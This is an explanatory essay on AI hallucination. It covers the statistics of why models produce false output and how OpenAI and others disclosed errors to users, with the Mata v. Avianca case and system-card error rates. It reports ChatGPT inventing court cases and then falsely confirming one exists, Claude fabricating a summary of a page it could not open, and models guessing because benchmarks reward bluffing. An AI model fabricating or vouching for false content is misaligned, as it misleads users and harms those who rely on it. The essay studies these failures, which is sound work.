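# How AI developers disclose hallucination, and what disclosure does to user trust

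## What hallucination is, and what disclosing it means

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, produce text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Some of that text is false, and it usually reads just like the true text. Researchers and developers call this false output hallucination, and the companies that sell these systems admit that it happens. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) says "ChatGPT also hallucinates." Any such statement is a disclosure, whether it comes from the model's developer or a company that builds a product on the model, and whether it appears under a chat box or deep in a contract.

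A hallucination is plausible output from a generative model that is presented as fact but is false or not supported by its source. An invented citation is the best-known kind. In April 2026 a senior prosecutor at the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which brings criminal cases in England and Wales, decided to continue a case against a boy for something he allegedly did at age 11. Her written record of the decision referred three times to R v J, a nonexistent case, and gave it a year and a Court of Appeal number. The High Court called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that the error had not changed the outcome, according to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026). The link to AI rests on the Guardian, which understands that the citation came from an AI response during an internet search. Rose (2026) reports in *CPS puts another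 fictitious case before High Court* that the CPS had already put a fictitious case before the same court once.

A model can also misreport a real source. Suppose a news article says the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but a model's summary says the agency rejected it. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) uses this hypothetical example to illustrate an "intrinsic" hallucination, one that contradicts the text the user supplied. R v J would be "extrinsic", since it conflicts with the world outside the conversation. Anyone with the article can catch the vaccine error, but catching R v J requires searching for something that doesn't exist. A summary that adds a correct fact missing from the article still counts as a hallucination under the definition, because the article doesn't support that fact.

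Misreported sources were common in 2025. Journalists graded more than 3,000 answers from four assistants for the European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2025) and found serious sourcing problems in 31 percent and major accuracy problems in 20 percent. Not all of these were hallucinations, since the categories include missing attributions and outdated facts. Where results could be compared with an earlier BBC test, the share of answers with a significant issue of any kind had fallen from 51 to 37 percent, according to the EBU and BBC.

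### Why prediction produces falsehoods

Developers first train a language model on an enormous body of text, adjusting it to give high probability to the words that come next. The text has no labels marking sentences true or false. The model can learn spelling and grammar without them, because these follow patterns that recur millions of times. But a person's date of birth follows no pattern, so the model cannot infer one that is missing from the text. It will still readily produce a date, because the text contains so many other people's birth dates. When OpenAI researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of their colleague Adam Tauman Kalai's doctoral dissertation, it gave three different titles, all wrong.

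Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, turned this intuition into a theorem. Imagine a sorting test in which half the statements are valid and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can double as a sorter: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Then

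error rate of the model ≥ 2 × (error rate of the sorter) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures one form of poor calibration. A model is calibrated if its confidence in its answers matches how often they are correct, so about 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are right. The first stage of training tends to make δ small.

If someone's birthday is absent from the training text, the best the model can do is spread its probability evenly over 365 dates. No date then clears the threshold of 1/364, so the sorter rejects the true date along with the false ones and gets half of its test wrong. The bound doubles that error rate to one, so the birthdays the model generates for this person will be wrong nearly every time. (The |V|/|E| term, one valid date against 364 false ones, accounts for lucky guesses.) The proof assumes error-free training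 text, so cleaner data would not solve the problem. In a related simplified setting, if 20 percent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, the model should hallucinate on at least 20 percent of birthday facts.

All of this describes the model before later training. That training removes many such errors, although the usual tests score a lucky guess higher than an admission of ignorance. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes that human feedback can also add errors, because raters prefer answers that agree with them.

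Whether developers could ever get rid of hallucination altogether is in dispute, I would say mostly because the two sides count differently.

 

Xu and colleagues proved in 2024 that every computable model hallucinates on some inputs. Their proof, which Cossio lays out, constructs a set of correct answers that differs from the model's output somewhere, however much training the model has had. But the proof assumes that each question has exactly one correct output, so "I don't know" also counts as a hallucination. OpenAI says hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can abstain, or decline to give a specific answer. Both positions can be right, because OpenAI doesn't count abstaining as hallucinating. A model that always abstained would never hallucinate in OpenAI's sense, but nobody would pay for it. Companies will have hallucinations to disclose as long as they sell models that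 answer most questions.

### The quarrel over the word

The term "hallucination" has many critics. The US standards agency NIST calls the problem "confabulation" in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), and notes a complaint that "hallucination" attributes human characteristics to a machine. "Confabulation" has much the same problem, since it is also a term from psychiatry, as *Confabulation* (2024) acknowledges, but it doesn't imply that the model perceives anything. Mills and Angell prefer "AI mirage", according to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), because a mirage misleads the onlooker and the word implies nothing about the machine's state of mind.

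In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), Hicks, Humphries and Slater propose replacing the word "hallucination" with "bullshit". They take the term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined a bullshitter as someone who doesn't care whether what he says is true. In Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, they contrast ChatGPT with Macbeth, whose normally reliable eyesight fails him when he sees a dagger that isn't there. ChatGPT produces true and false sentences by the same process, which doesn't check either against the world. They also worry that saying a program hallucinates can draw attention away from the people who built it or used it.

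If they are right, a notice that a chatbot "can make mistakes" is a little misleading, because it suggests a process that aims at truth and occasionally fails. But they go too far in doubting that the output has any connection to an internal representation. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites research finding that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. So something inside them separates likely truths from likely falsehoods, at least roughly. Without it, a developer could hardly mark individual answers as doubtful.

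### Where developers disclose, and why

The warning under the chat box reaches nearly everyone who uses the product, while they are using it. It has room for perhaps ten words. It is the same for every answer, so it doesn't help users tell a sound answer from an invented one, and regular users presumably stop noticing it.

A developer can tell the user something about a particular answer only in the answer itself, for example with a confidence figure, a highlighted phrase, or a plain "I don't know". The signal reaches the ideal reader, the person who asked the question, but it usually comes from the same system whose reliability is in doubt.

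Help pages probably attract people who already suspect a problem, along with teachers and IT managers who have to write guidance for others. They give a developer space to explain which kinds of question go wrong and how to check an answer. Hardly anyone reads the terms of use until there is a dispute, when lawyers read them closely. The terms are the only place where a company can ask the user to accept a condition, such as not relying on the output.

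The system card, the technical document that a developer publishes with a model, is for researchers, journalists and large customers. It can report error rates and explain how the developer measured them, but this doesn't help someone who sees only the chat window. Executives' public remarks reach the widest audience, because the press carries them to people who have never used the product. An executive can say in ordinary speech how far to trust the product, and can be much blunter than a contract, but is also selling it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a June 2026 review of research on how people use AI advice, points out that marketing can suppress the skepticism that a disclaimer is meant to raise.

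A company may disclose hallucination to inform users, to change what they do, or to limit its own liability. Each aim requires different evidence of success. A survey can establish whether users believe that the system makes errors, but someone has to watch them use it to find out whether they act differently, and a court decides the question of liability. A disclosure can easily achieve one aim without achieving the others. A clause in the terms of use might help a company in litigation while informing almost nobody, and a user who knows the warning may still paste answers into emails without reading them.

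### Trust, skepticism, verification and reliance

Trust is an attitude toward a system, while reliance is the behavior of letting its answer affect a decision. Blanchard and colleagues place skepticism and verification between the two. Skepticism is recognizing that an answer may be inaccurate or need checking, and verification is checking it against another source. They subdivide verification because a person can check an answer and still miss the error.

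Suppose a law student gets a case citation from a chatbot she has trusted for months. The case name looks odd to her, so she is skeptical. She tries to verify the citation, but fails because she finds a real case with a similar name and stops there. She then relies on the citation by putting it in her essay. A classmate with a deadline might feel the same doubt and cite the case without checking. Another might leave it out without checking, and so avoid the error without learning that there was one. Most experiments record reliance, which here would mean counting the citations in the finished essays, and that count would show very little about whether each student doubted the citation or tried to verify it.

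Users can become skeptical because something in an answer looks implausible or inconsistent, or because they know that AI often gets certain kinds of information wrong, such as citations or policy details. A general warning doesn't identify which answers or kinds of information to doubt. It does remind users to ask whether a statement is true, which people in the middle of a task seldom do unprompted.

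Overreliance is following the system when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. Appropriate reliance avoids both. Suppose a chatbot gives ten answers, two of them wrong, and a user with no warning follows all ten. If a warning makes the user doubt five of them at random, those five will include, on average, four right answers and one wrong one.

| What the user does | Right answers followed (of 8) | Wrong answers followed (of 2) | Appropriate decisions (of 10) |
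|---|---|---|---|
| No warning, follows everything | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Warning, discards the five doubted answers | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Warning, checks the five doubted answers successfully | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| A signal marks exactly the two wrong answers | 8 | 0 | 10 |

In the second row, the warning cuts the number of answers the user relies on from ten to five and halves overreliance. But the user is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and makes five appropriate decisions instead of eight. An experimenter who measured only reliance and overreliance would still call the warning a success. In the third row, the user gets the same warning and doubts the same answers, and does better only because they check those answers instead of rejecting them.

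The outcome in the second row can still be worthwhile when errors are serious. The user loses four right answers for each wrong one avoided, which is worth it for a drug dose but probably not for a restaurant tip. That ratio depends on how often the system errs. If one answer in a hundred is wrong, indiscriminate doubt loses ninety-nine right answers for each error it prevents, so a warning that only lowers reliance across the board becomes less worthwhile as models improve.

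## ChatGPT's warnings to users, 2022 to 2026

### The launch post

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the first limitation it listed in the launch post was that ChatGPT "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers" (OpenAI, 2022). The word "plausible-sounding" is useful because people who expect errors to be obvious will miss these. OpenAI left that word out of the short warnings it put into the product itself.

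The post also gave three reasons the fault was hard to fix, all of which come from how OpenAI trained the model. Human trainers first wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate these conversations. Trainers then ranked alternative answers from best to worst. OpenAI used the rankings to build a second model that scores answers, and adjusted ChatGPT until its answers scored well.

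The first reason was that the scoring stage had no "source of truth". The scores reflected what trainers liked, and a trainer who doesn't spot an invented reference may well prefer it to an honest but vaguer answer. (OpenAI admitted in the same list that its trainers favored longer answers that look more comprehensive.) The second reason was that a model trained to be more cautious also declines questions it could have answered correctly. So the number of false answers at launch was partly OpenAI's choice, since it could have reduced that number by accepting more refusals.

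The third reason is that in the imitation stage, people write sample answers based on what they know, but the ideal answer depends on what the model has learned. If a trainer writes down an obscure poet's birthplace and the model hasn't learned it, the answer trains the model to name birthplaces without having the facts. If the trainer writes "I'm not sure" and the model has learned the birthplace, the answer trains it to withhold what it has learned.

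Users also couldn't rely on ChatGPT's statements that it didn't know an answer. According to the post, slightly rewording the question could produce a correct answer.

These warnings were unusually frank for a product launch. But in the same post, OpenAI also advertised that ChatGPT could "admit its mistakes" and "challenge incorrect premises". In one sample exchange, the user asked about Christopher Columbus coming to the US in 2015. ChatGPT pointed out that Columbus died in 1506, while an older OpenAI model described the visit as if it had happened. Readers could reasonably have concluded that ChatGPT was good at catching falsehoods.

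Meta released Galactica, a language model for scientific work, that month. It also came with warnings about hallucination, but Meta withdrew it within days, which suggests that a candid warning doesn't protect a product from its critics. ChatGPT's better reception probably had more to do with what OpenAI was offering. Invented references defeat the purpose of a scientific literature summary, but ChatGPT was a free "research preview" that people could use for poems or computer code. OpenAI also invited them to report its faults, with a contest offering up to $500 in credits.

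### The chat window and the terms

Most people who tried ChatGPT saw its homepage but presumably not the launch post. The homepage had three short lists, headed examples, capabilities and limitations. One of the nine points read "May occasionally generate incorrect information". New users also got a notice that the system might occasionally generate "incorrect or misleading information".

The homepage line is weaker than the launch post. The launch post's "sometimes writes" states that errors happen, while the homepage's "may occasionally generate" states only that they could. Because the homepage line is only five words long, it leaves out the launch post's explanation. It also describes errors as occasional without giving a figure to support this.

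By May 2023 OpenAI also had a warning on every page of the interface: "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts." The programmer and blogger Simon Willison quoted it in full in *ChatGPT should include inline tips* (2023), where he argued that it was inadequate. This version drops "occasionally" and seems to specify what can go wrong, although "facts" covers nearly everything. Like the homepage line, it includes no instructions for the user.

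The instruction was in the terms of use. Ray (2023), in *If You Think It 'Thinks,' Think Again*, an article for New York lawyers, quoted the accuracy clause as it stood that year. It has the same phrase about people, places and facts, so the line in the interface looks like a shortened version of it. The clause also gives a cause, "the probabilistic nature of machine learning", and makes users responsible for evaluating the output "as appropriate for your use case", including by having a human review it. A user who read only the chat window would have learned neither why the errors occur nor what to do about them. (How much such wording protects OpenAI is a separate matter, which a Georgia court took up in the defamation case Walters v. OpenAI.)

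OpenAI was even blunter with specialists. In the system card for GPT-4, released in March 2023, it wrote that the model "maintains a tendency to make up facts, to double-down on incorrect information". Ray quotes this passage too, along with OpenAI's prediction that people would check less as mistakes became harder to notice and trust in the model grew. Tech Policy Press' *How should companies communicate the risks of large language models to users* credited OpenAI for publishing the 60-page card, but criticized the gap between the risks OpenAI knew about and those it made clear to the average ChatGPT user. The wording supports this criticism, because "may produce inaccurate information" describes the same behavior as "make up facts" but would not make a lawyer worry about a citation.

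### Mata v. Avianca

Steven Schwartz, a lawyer who hadn't worried about his citations, was by then in serious trouble. His client, Roberto Mata, had sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart hit his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca replied that Mata had sued after the two-year limit set by the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Schwartz wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused that limit.

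Schwartz mostly handled injury claims in state courts and didn't know this area of law. His firm's research service wasn't giving him full access to federal cases, so he tried ChatGPT, which he had heard about from his family and the press. He first asked it to argue his side and got general statements with no cases. He then asked for case law, specific holdings and more cases. "The chatbot complied by making them up," wrote the federal judge, P. Kevin Castel, in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, which gives a full history. Schwartz put the cases in a brief, and his colleague Peter LoDuca signed and filed it on 1 March 2023 without reading any of the cases.

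In his *Affidavit*, sworn that May, Schwartz (2023) said of ChatGPT that he had been "unaware of the possibility that its content could be false". He told the court in June that he had taken ChatGPT for "a super search engine". When the other side couldn't find the cases, he assumed they were unpublished or hard to access.

A search engine can lead to a page with errors in it, but the page exists. Someone who thinks ChatGPT works the same way can read the warning that it "may occasionally generate incorrect information", believe it, and still have no reason to suspect that an entire court decision is fictional. His lawyers, Maulsby, Minkoff and Alger (2023), argued in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* that the homepage line "could apply to virtually any web searches" and would hardly lead a reasonable person to expect invented cases.

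They had an obvious interest in blaming the wording, but they were right about it. It's less clear what Schwartz had read. His lawyers said he didn't recall seeing the additional warnings for first-time users, and probably hadn't, because he had already used ChatGPT once or twice for fun with his children. Judge Castel found that he had not used it before, in which case those warnings should have appeared. Castel didn't pursue the point, and his opinion doesn't discuss OpenAI's warnings.

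Ray answers that a lawyer trying a new tool should look up what its developer discloses, and that OpenAI's documents would have told Schwartz what he needed to know. That is fair professional advice, but one of the two main documents she relies on came too late for the first filing. OpenAI released GPT-4 and its system card on 14 March, two weeks after LoDuca filed the brief. The card was available when Schwartz went back to ChatGPT in April, but by then he had stronger reasons for doubt than the card could give him.

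Avianca's lawyers had reported on 15 March that they couldn't locate most of the cases, and listed seven by name. In April the court ordered copies of the decisions. Schwartz knew of free websites where he could look up a citation. At some point he searched for one of the cases, Varghese v. China Southern Airlines, and couldn't find it. He asked ChatGPT for the decisions instead. Its text for Varghese begins as a wrongful death claim and turns into a man's complaint that he missed a flight from Bangkok because of overbooking. Castel called the legal analysis "gibberish". LoDuca submitted this and the other excerpts under oath on 25 April, and neither he nor Schwartz told the court about the failed search.

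The court punished them mainly for this later conduct. Castel wrote that the record would "look quite different" if they had owned up in March or April. He saw nothing "inherently improper" in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers have a duty to ensure that their filings are accurate. Because the court had started the sanctions proceedings itself, it had to find bad faith, which includes deliberately avoiding the truth but not sloppy research alone. Castel found that Schwartz acted in bad faith because he had strong signs that two of the cases didn't exist and avoided confirming it, and because he misled the court, for instance by saying that ChatGPT had only supplemented his research when he had no other research. He found that LoDuca did so by vouching for papers he hadn't checked and by lying about a vacation to get more time. On 22 June Castel ordered the two men and their firm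 to pay $5,000 and to write to Mata and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

Schwartz's story is weak evidence that the warning failed, though people often cite it as proof, because he also carried on after much more specific warnings from opposing counsel and the court. But his false belief about ChatGPT let him explain those warnings away. When a case couldn't be found, the best explanation he could think of was that it was "unpublished". A notice that ChatGPT invents court cases would have given him the correct explanation.

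Schwartz eventually asked ChatGPT whether Varghese was a real case. ChatGPT answered that it "does indeed exist" and could be found on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main legal databases. Schwartz gave the court conflicting accounts of when and why he asked. Asking a system to confirm a citation it produced doesn't verify the citation, and neither of the one-line warnings would have told a user that.

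### The critics of 2023

Schwartz's lawyers cited a journalist, James Vincent, for their complaint about the homepage line. In *OpenAI isn’t doing enough to make ChatGPT’s limitations clear*, published in The Verge on 30 May 2023, days after the Mata story broke, Vincent argued that the same warning would be more or less true of Wikipedia, Google or the front page of The New York Times. He thought Schwartz deserved plenty of blame, but also that people had spent a generation learning to type questions into a box and get answers, and were using ChatGPT the same way. Search engines return links, which encourage users to look further, whereas ChatGPT returned finished prose in a confident, helpful tone. Vincent doubted that a sentence or two of disclaimer could overcome that.

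He also tested the word "occasionally" by asking ChatGPT for books on measurement, a subject he knows something about. Two of the ten titles it gave him didn't exist. The sample is tiny, but it points to a difficulty with any single warning, whatever adverb it uses, because how often ChatGPT is wrong depends heavily on the question. "Occasionally" might have been a fair average over everything people asked in 2023, including requests to shorten an email, and still have badly understated the errors in lists of books or court cases.

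Vincent suggested that ChatGPT recognize requests that tend to go wrong and add a caution to the answer. A request for citations would bring a reminder to check them, and a question about whether a text was AI-generated would bring a warning that ChatGPT can't judge that. A professor at Texas A&M had recently asked ChatGPT that question about his students' essays and threatened to fail the class after it labeled all of them AI-written.

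Willison, writing the same day, agreed. OpenAI had been training ChatGPT to include cautions in its answers, but he found that the same prompt produced one on some attempts and not on others. He wanted the interface to display warnings that fit the request, separately from the model's text. In his mock-up, a prompt like Schwartz's brings up a notice that ChatGPT is "very likely to invent realistic cases". He admitted that this would be a lot of work, since OpenAI might need hundreds of notices and probably another language model to decide when to show them.

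The developer Max Woolf soon built a prototype of the idea and asked it about "Max v. Woolf", a case he had made up. The legal warning appeared, followed by a detailed account of the case as a British plagiarism suit. In July 2023 Willison found similar warnings in Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. When he asked for a summary of a nonexistent web page, the interface displayed "Claude can't visit links. Responses may contain hallucination", and Claude then invented a summary.

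That notice is much better than a fixed line because it appears when the risk is high and states the cause. It's also a little absurd, because software that can detect an impossible request could decline it instead. Such notices make more sense where the answer might be right, as with a list of court cases that mixes real and invented ones.

Willison also thought that OpenAI's language was far too gentle. In *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them* (2023), written before the Mata story broke, he proposed telling the public exactly that. He accepted the objection that a program has no intentions and so can't lie, but thought the inaccuracy was justified because people immediately understand "ChatGPT will lie to you". He wasn't trying to scare people off the tools, which he said he used daily with great success. His wording does have a drawback he didn't dwell on. People who suspect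 a liar look for a motive, but ChatGPT's false citations have no motive and appear just as often when nobody has anything to gain.

### OpenAI's side

OpenAI can fairly say it never hid the problem. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, warned people early on not to use ChatGPT for anything important, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI founder warns against ChatGPT use for important things*. Ashley Pantuliano, an associate general counsel at OpenAI, was more encouraging. She told a webinar that ChatGPT was a helpful starting point for legal research, but cautioned that it can produce inaccurate information, according to Legal Dive. Schwartz's mistake was roughly to rely on ChatGPT for legal research without allowing for those inaccuracies.

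By 2025 Altman was expressing some surprise at how little effect the warnings had had. He said people have "a very high degree of trust in ChatGPT", which he found interesting given that AI hallucinates. *Why do chatbots make so many mistakes*, in Psychiatric Times, urged readers to take his remark seriously as a warning. The remark also amounts to an admission that, in his view, users still trusted ChatGPT a great deal after more than two years of notices in the product.

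Nick Turley, as head of ChatGPT, has advised people to treat it as a "second opinion" and not as their main source of facts. This is more useful than a warning that it "may produce inaccurate information", because it tells people how to use ChatGPT. But it assumes they have another source to compare it with. A patient with a doctor does, but someone who turned to ChatGPT because they couldn't afford a lawyer does not. OpenAI's *Responsible and safe use of AI* (2026) similarly assumes access to an expert when it advises users to consult a qualified one before acting on important legal, medical or financial matters.

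OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* is its fullest statement for ordinary users. In the late October 2026 version, OpenAI addresses much of the criticism from 2023. It defines the word "hallucination" and warns that ChatGPT can sound confident when it is wrong, which restores a point missing from the early interface warnings. Its examples include invented quotes, studies and citations, so a lawyer in Schwartz's position would find his problem described. OpenAI also states that ChatGPT can't reliably tell whether a text is AI-generated, which would have helped the professor in Texas.

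The advice is also specific. Users should treat an answer as a first draft, always verify quotes, data and references, and open the links that ChatGPT supplies. The last instruction reflects wider access to web search, which only paying customers had in May 2023 and which OpenAI now turns on by default. ChatGPT is now largely a search engine, so Vincent's complaint that people were using it as one is somewhat weaker. Users can check a linked source in seconds, but they still have to open it.

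OpenAI's help page doesn't indicate how often these things happen beyond "sometimes", the word OpenAI used in 2022. Readers who want figures have to go to the system cards. The page contains most of the warning that OpenAI's critics asked for, but Vincent and Willison wanted users to see it when asking ChatGPT for a citation.

| When | Where | How it describes the errors | What it asks the user to do |
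|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | ChatGPT launch post | "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers" | Report problems |
| May 2023 | ChatGPT homepage | "May occasionally generate incorrect information" | Nothing |
| May 2023 | Every ChatGPT page | "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts" | Nothing |
| 2023 | OpenAI's terms of use | "incorrect Output" | Evaluate accuracy, including by human review |
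| July 2023 | Claude, after a request to read a link | "Responses may contain hallucination" | Nothing |
| October 2026 | ChatGPT help page | "incorrect or misleading outputs", with invented citations among the examples | Verify important information, open the links |

### Invented citations since Mata

When the Mata story broke, Willison suspected that it would spread widely enough to "inoculate" lawyers against making the same mistake. Two years later, he called this naive in *AI Hallucination Cases* (Willison, 2025), which linked to a database of such cases. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the HEC Paris business school, had started the database that April. By 23 November 2026, it held 2,334 cases, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

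Charlotin counts court decisions, not filings. He includes cases in which a court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use is only alleged. The total leaves out fake citations that nobody noticed and those that a judge noticed but did not mention. It includes false quotations and misrepresented cases as well as invented ones. His coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to get.

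Nadia Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the people involved were representing themselves, but more than 800 decisions concern licensed lawyers. The entries for spring 2026 also include a prosecutor and a judge in Georgia, and an arbitrator in Quebec whose award a court annulled for relying on nonexistent authorities. Several entries name research tools made specifically for lawyers, including one from LexisNexis, where ChatGPT had told Schwartz he would find Varghese.

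Charlotin doesn't think the total is large, all things considered, and its growth may have stopped accelerating. He counts 462 cases from the first quarter of 2026, 435 from the second, 376 from the third, and 117 from the fourth by late November. Part of this decline is probably due to decisions reaching him late. A copy of the database from early May 2026 lists 1,398 cases, and it grew by 936 over the next six and a half months. But his figures for the second, third and fourth quarters add up to only 928, even including April. Some of the additions must therefore be older decisions, and he will presumably find more from the recent quarters as well.

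Even a flat count would be fairly good news, because lawyers are using AI more. Hicks cites a survey in which 96 percent of summer associates, law students working at firms over the summer, said they used AI at work, up from 80 percent a year earlier. She is more concerned about errors that are harder to catch, such as citing a real case that doesn't support the point or that a higher court has since overturned. Someone has to read the decision to catch a misdescribed case, while a free lookup tool will expose an invented one in seconds.

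Charlotin attributes the decline in fake court citations largely to better models and tools. If he is right, the decline is weak evidence that lawyers are checking citations more often or that users have started to heed the warnings.

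## Error rates in system cards

Charlotin credits better models and tools for the recent decline in fake court citations. Developers test how often their models hallucinate and publish many of the results in system cards. Outsiders can use these results to check whether the models have improved, but only roughly, because companies use the phrase "hallucination rate" for several different quantities.

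### How the tests work

The simplest test is a closed-book quiz. The tester asks a question with one short, undisputed answer and doesn't let the model search the web, so it has to answer from what it learned in training. SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, has 4,326 of these questions. Kalai and colleagues quote one about the years in which Santa Anna, the Mexican general, was vice president. A grader, usually another language model, marks each response as correct, wrong or an abstention.

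SimpleQA also has a 1,000-question version. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, about half of its questions cover politics, science and art, and three in five answers are a date, a person or a number. The questions are more like trivia than what most people use ChatGPT for.

A quiz also can't measure errors in a long reply, such as a biography with thirty true statements and two false ones. For these, testers break the reply into separate claims and check each one. OpenAI did this for its GPT-5 models in August 2025, using two sets of prompts called LongFact, which ask for detailed explanations of concepts or of particular objects, and another called FActScore, which asks for biographies. It ran all three with web search off and then on. Two charts in the GPT-5 system card, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, give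 the share of wrong claims for gpt-5-thinking and its predecessor, o3.

| Model | Web search | LongFact-Concepts | LongFact-Objects | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | Off | 1.1% | 1.4% | 3.7% |
| gpt-5-thinking | On | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| o3 | Off | 5.9% | 7.9% | 24.2% |
| o3 | On | 4.5% | 5.1% | 5.7% |

Search made the biggest difference on biographies, where o3's hallucination rate was 24 percent without search and 6 percent with it. Biographies are full of dates and minor details that may have appeared only once or twice in a model's training data but that it can look up in seconds. A hallucination rate is therefore of little use without a note on whether the model could search.

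OpenAI also checked claims in answers to real ChatGPT traffic, with search on. In *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, gpt-5-thinking got 4.5 percent of its claims wrong and made at least one major error in 4.8 percent of its answers. For o3, the figures were 12.7 and 22 percent. These are probably the most useful numbers in the card for an ordinary user, because they come from questions people actually asked. On average, gpt-5-thinking made 7.2 correct claims per answer, so it made roughly one wrong claim for every three answers. Most of those errors were presumably minor, since so few answers contained a major one.

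### One quiz, several error rates

In its post on why models hallucinate, OpenAI compared two small reasoning models on SimpleQA, using figures from the GPT-5 card. gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52 percent of the questions and got 22 percent right and 26 percent wrong. Its predecessor, o4-mini, abstained on 1 percent and got 24 percent right and 75 percent wrong.

o4-mini is two percentage points more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini because it answered almost every question, but it also gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. Someone choosing by accuracy would still pick o4-mini. If gpt-5-thinking-mini had guessed at every question it declined and got only one in twenty of them right, its accuracy would have risen to almost 25 percent, higher than o4-mini's.

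OpenAI's post leaves out how often each model was wrong when it chose to answer. Even gpt-5-thinking-mini, the more careful of the two, was wrong in 26 out of every 48 answers, or 54 percent. For o4-mini, the figure is 75 out of every 99, or 76 percent.

| Measure | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right, out of all questions | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong, out of all questions | 26% | 75% |
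| Wrong, out of questions answered | 54% | 76% |
| Wrong, out of questions not answered correctly | 33% | 99% |
| Right minus wrong, per 100 questions | −4 | −51 |

Each of the three middle rows could be called a hallucination rate, and for the newer model they range from 26 to 54 percent. OpenAI uses the first of them for SimpleQA. AA-Omniscience, an independent benchmark, uses the "wrong, out of questions not answered correctly" row, which measures how often the model makes up an answer when it doesn't have the right one. Anthropic prefers right minus wrong, which it calls the net score. On that measure, a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would score zero, which is higher than both models.

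gpt-5-thinking-mini does much better on every measure except accuracy. The chat window showed none of these differences, because it displayed the same warning whichever model produced the answer.

### Why guessing pays

In a September 2025 paper for OpenAI, Kalai and his co-authors based an explanation of hallucination on this pattern. Their theorem about birthdays covers the first stage of training. They argue that some false answers survive the later stages, in which developers try to remove them, because developers are guided by test scores and most tests don't penalize wrong answers.

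If a test gives one point for a correct answer and zero for a wrong answer or an abstention, a model with probability *p* of being right scores *p* points on average by answering and zero by abstaining. Answering is therefore better however small *p* is, even for a 1-in-365 guess at a birthday.

Now suppose a wrong answer costs *L* points. Answering is worth, on average,

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*

and abstaining is still worth zero. The first quantity is positive only when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). A tester who wants the model to answer only when its confidence is above some threshold *t* can therefore set the penalty at

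*L* = *t*/(1 − *t*)

For a threshold of 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model that is 60 percent confident then expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it should abstain. At 80 percent confidence it expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. Under plain accuracy scoring, the 60 percent guess would have been worth 0.6 points and abstaining would have been a mistake. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2. The version that appeared in Nature the following April has 3.)

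The paper also looked at how ten influential benchmarks score "I don't know". Nine gave it no credit, including GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and SWE-bench, which tests software repairs. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, though its rubric may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. The paper argues that one more specialized hallucination test won't change much if nearly every test developers care about rewards bluffing. It proposes that existing tests state the penalty for wrong answers in the question itself, a format it calls an open rubric.

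For the Nature version of their paper, Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on all of SimpleQA, with and without a simple safeguard. With the safeguard, the model answered each question twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. When the questions didn't mention scoring, the safeguard reduced errors in all four models but also lowered accuracy, from 71 to 61 percent for Gemini. A developer looking only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the questions stated a penalty for errors and the testers applied it, the safeguard improved every model's score.

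Just stating the penalty also helped. With a one-point penalty for wrong answers, Grok 4's net score without the safeguard rose from 2 to 22 per 100 questions, and GPT-5's rose from 5 to 18. These models can decline to answer more often when told the penalty, but they still answer too often. With penalties of three or nine points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

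### Objections

The argument establishes what the tests reward, but not that the tests are why models guess. OpenAI concedes in its post that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". The company also released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though the model abstained on half the quiz and was less accurate than its predecessor, so a developer can evidently resist the incentive. Kalai and colleagues reply that scores influence all of development, including the choice of data and algorithms, so the tests can push models toward guessing without deciding every release. That is plausible, but their experiment only changed the prompts given to finished models. They didn't train a model under the new scoring to see whether it hallucinated less.

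OpenAI hasn't taken much of its researchers' advice about headline scores either. A year after the paper, it announced GPT-6 Astra with scores of 96.0 percent on GPQA Diamond and 57.2 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The paper lists both benchmarks among those that give no credit for "I don't know".

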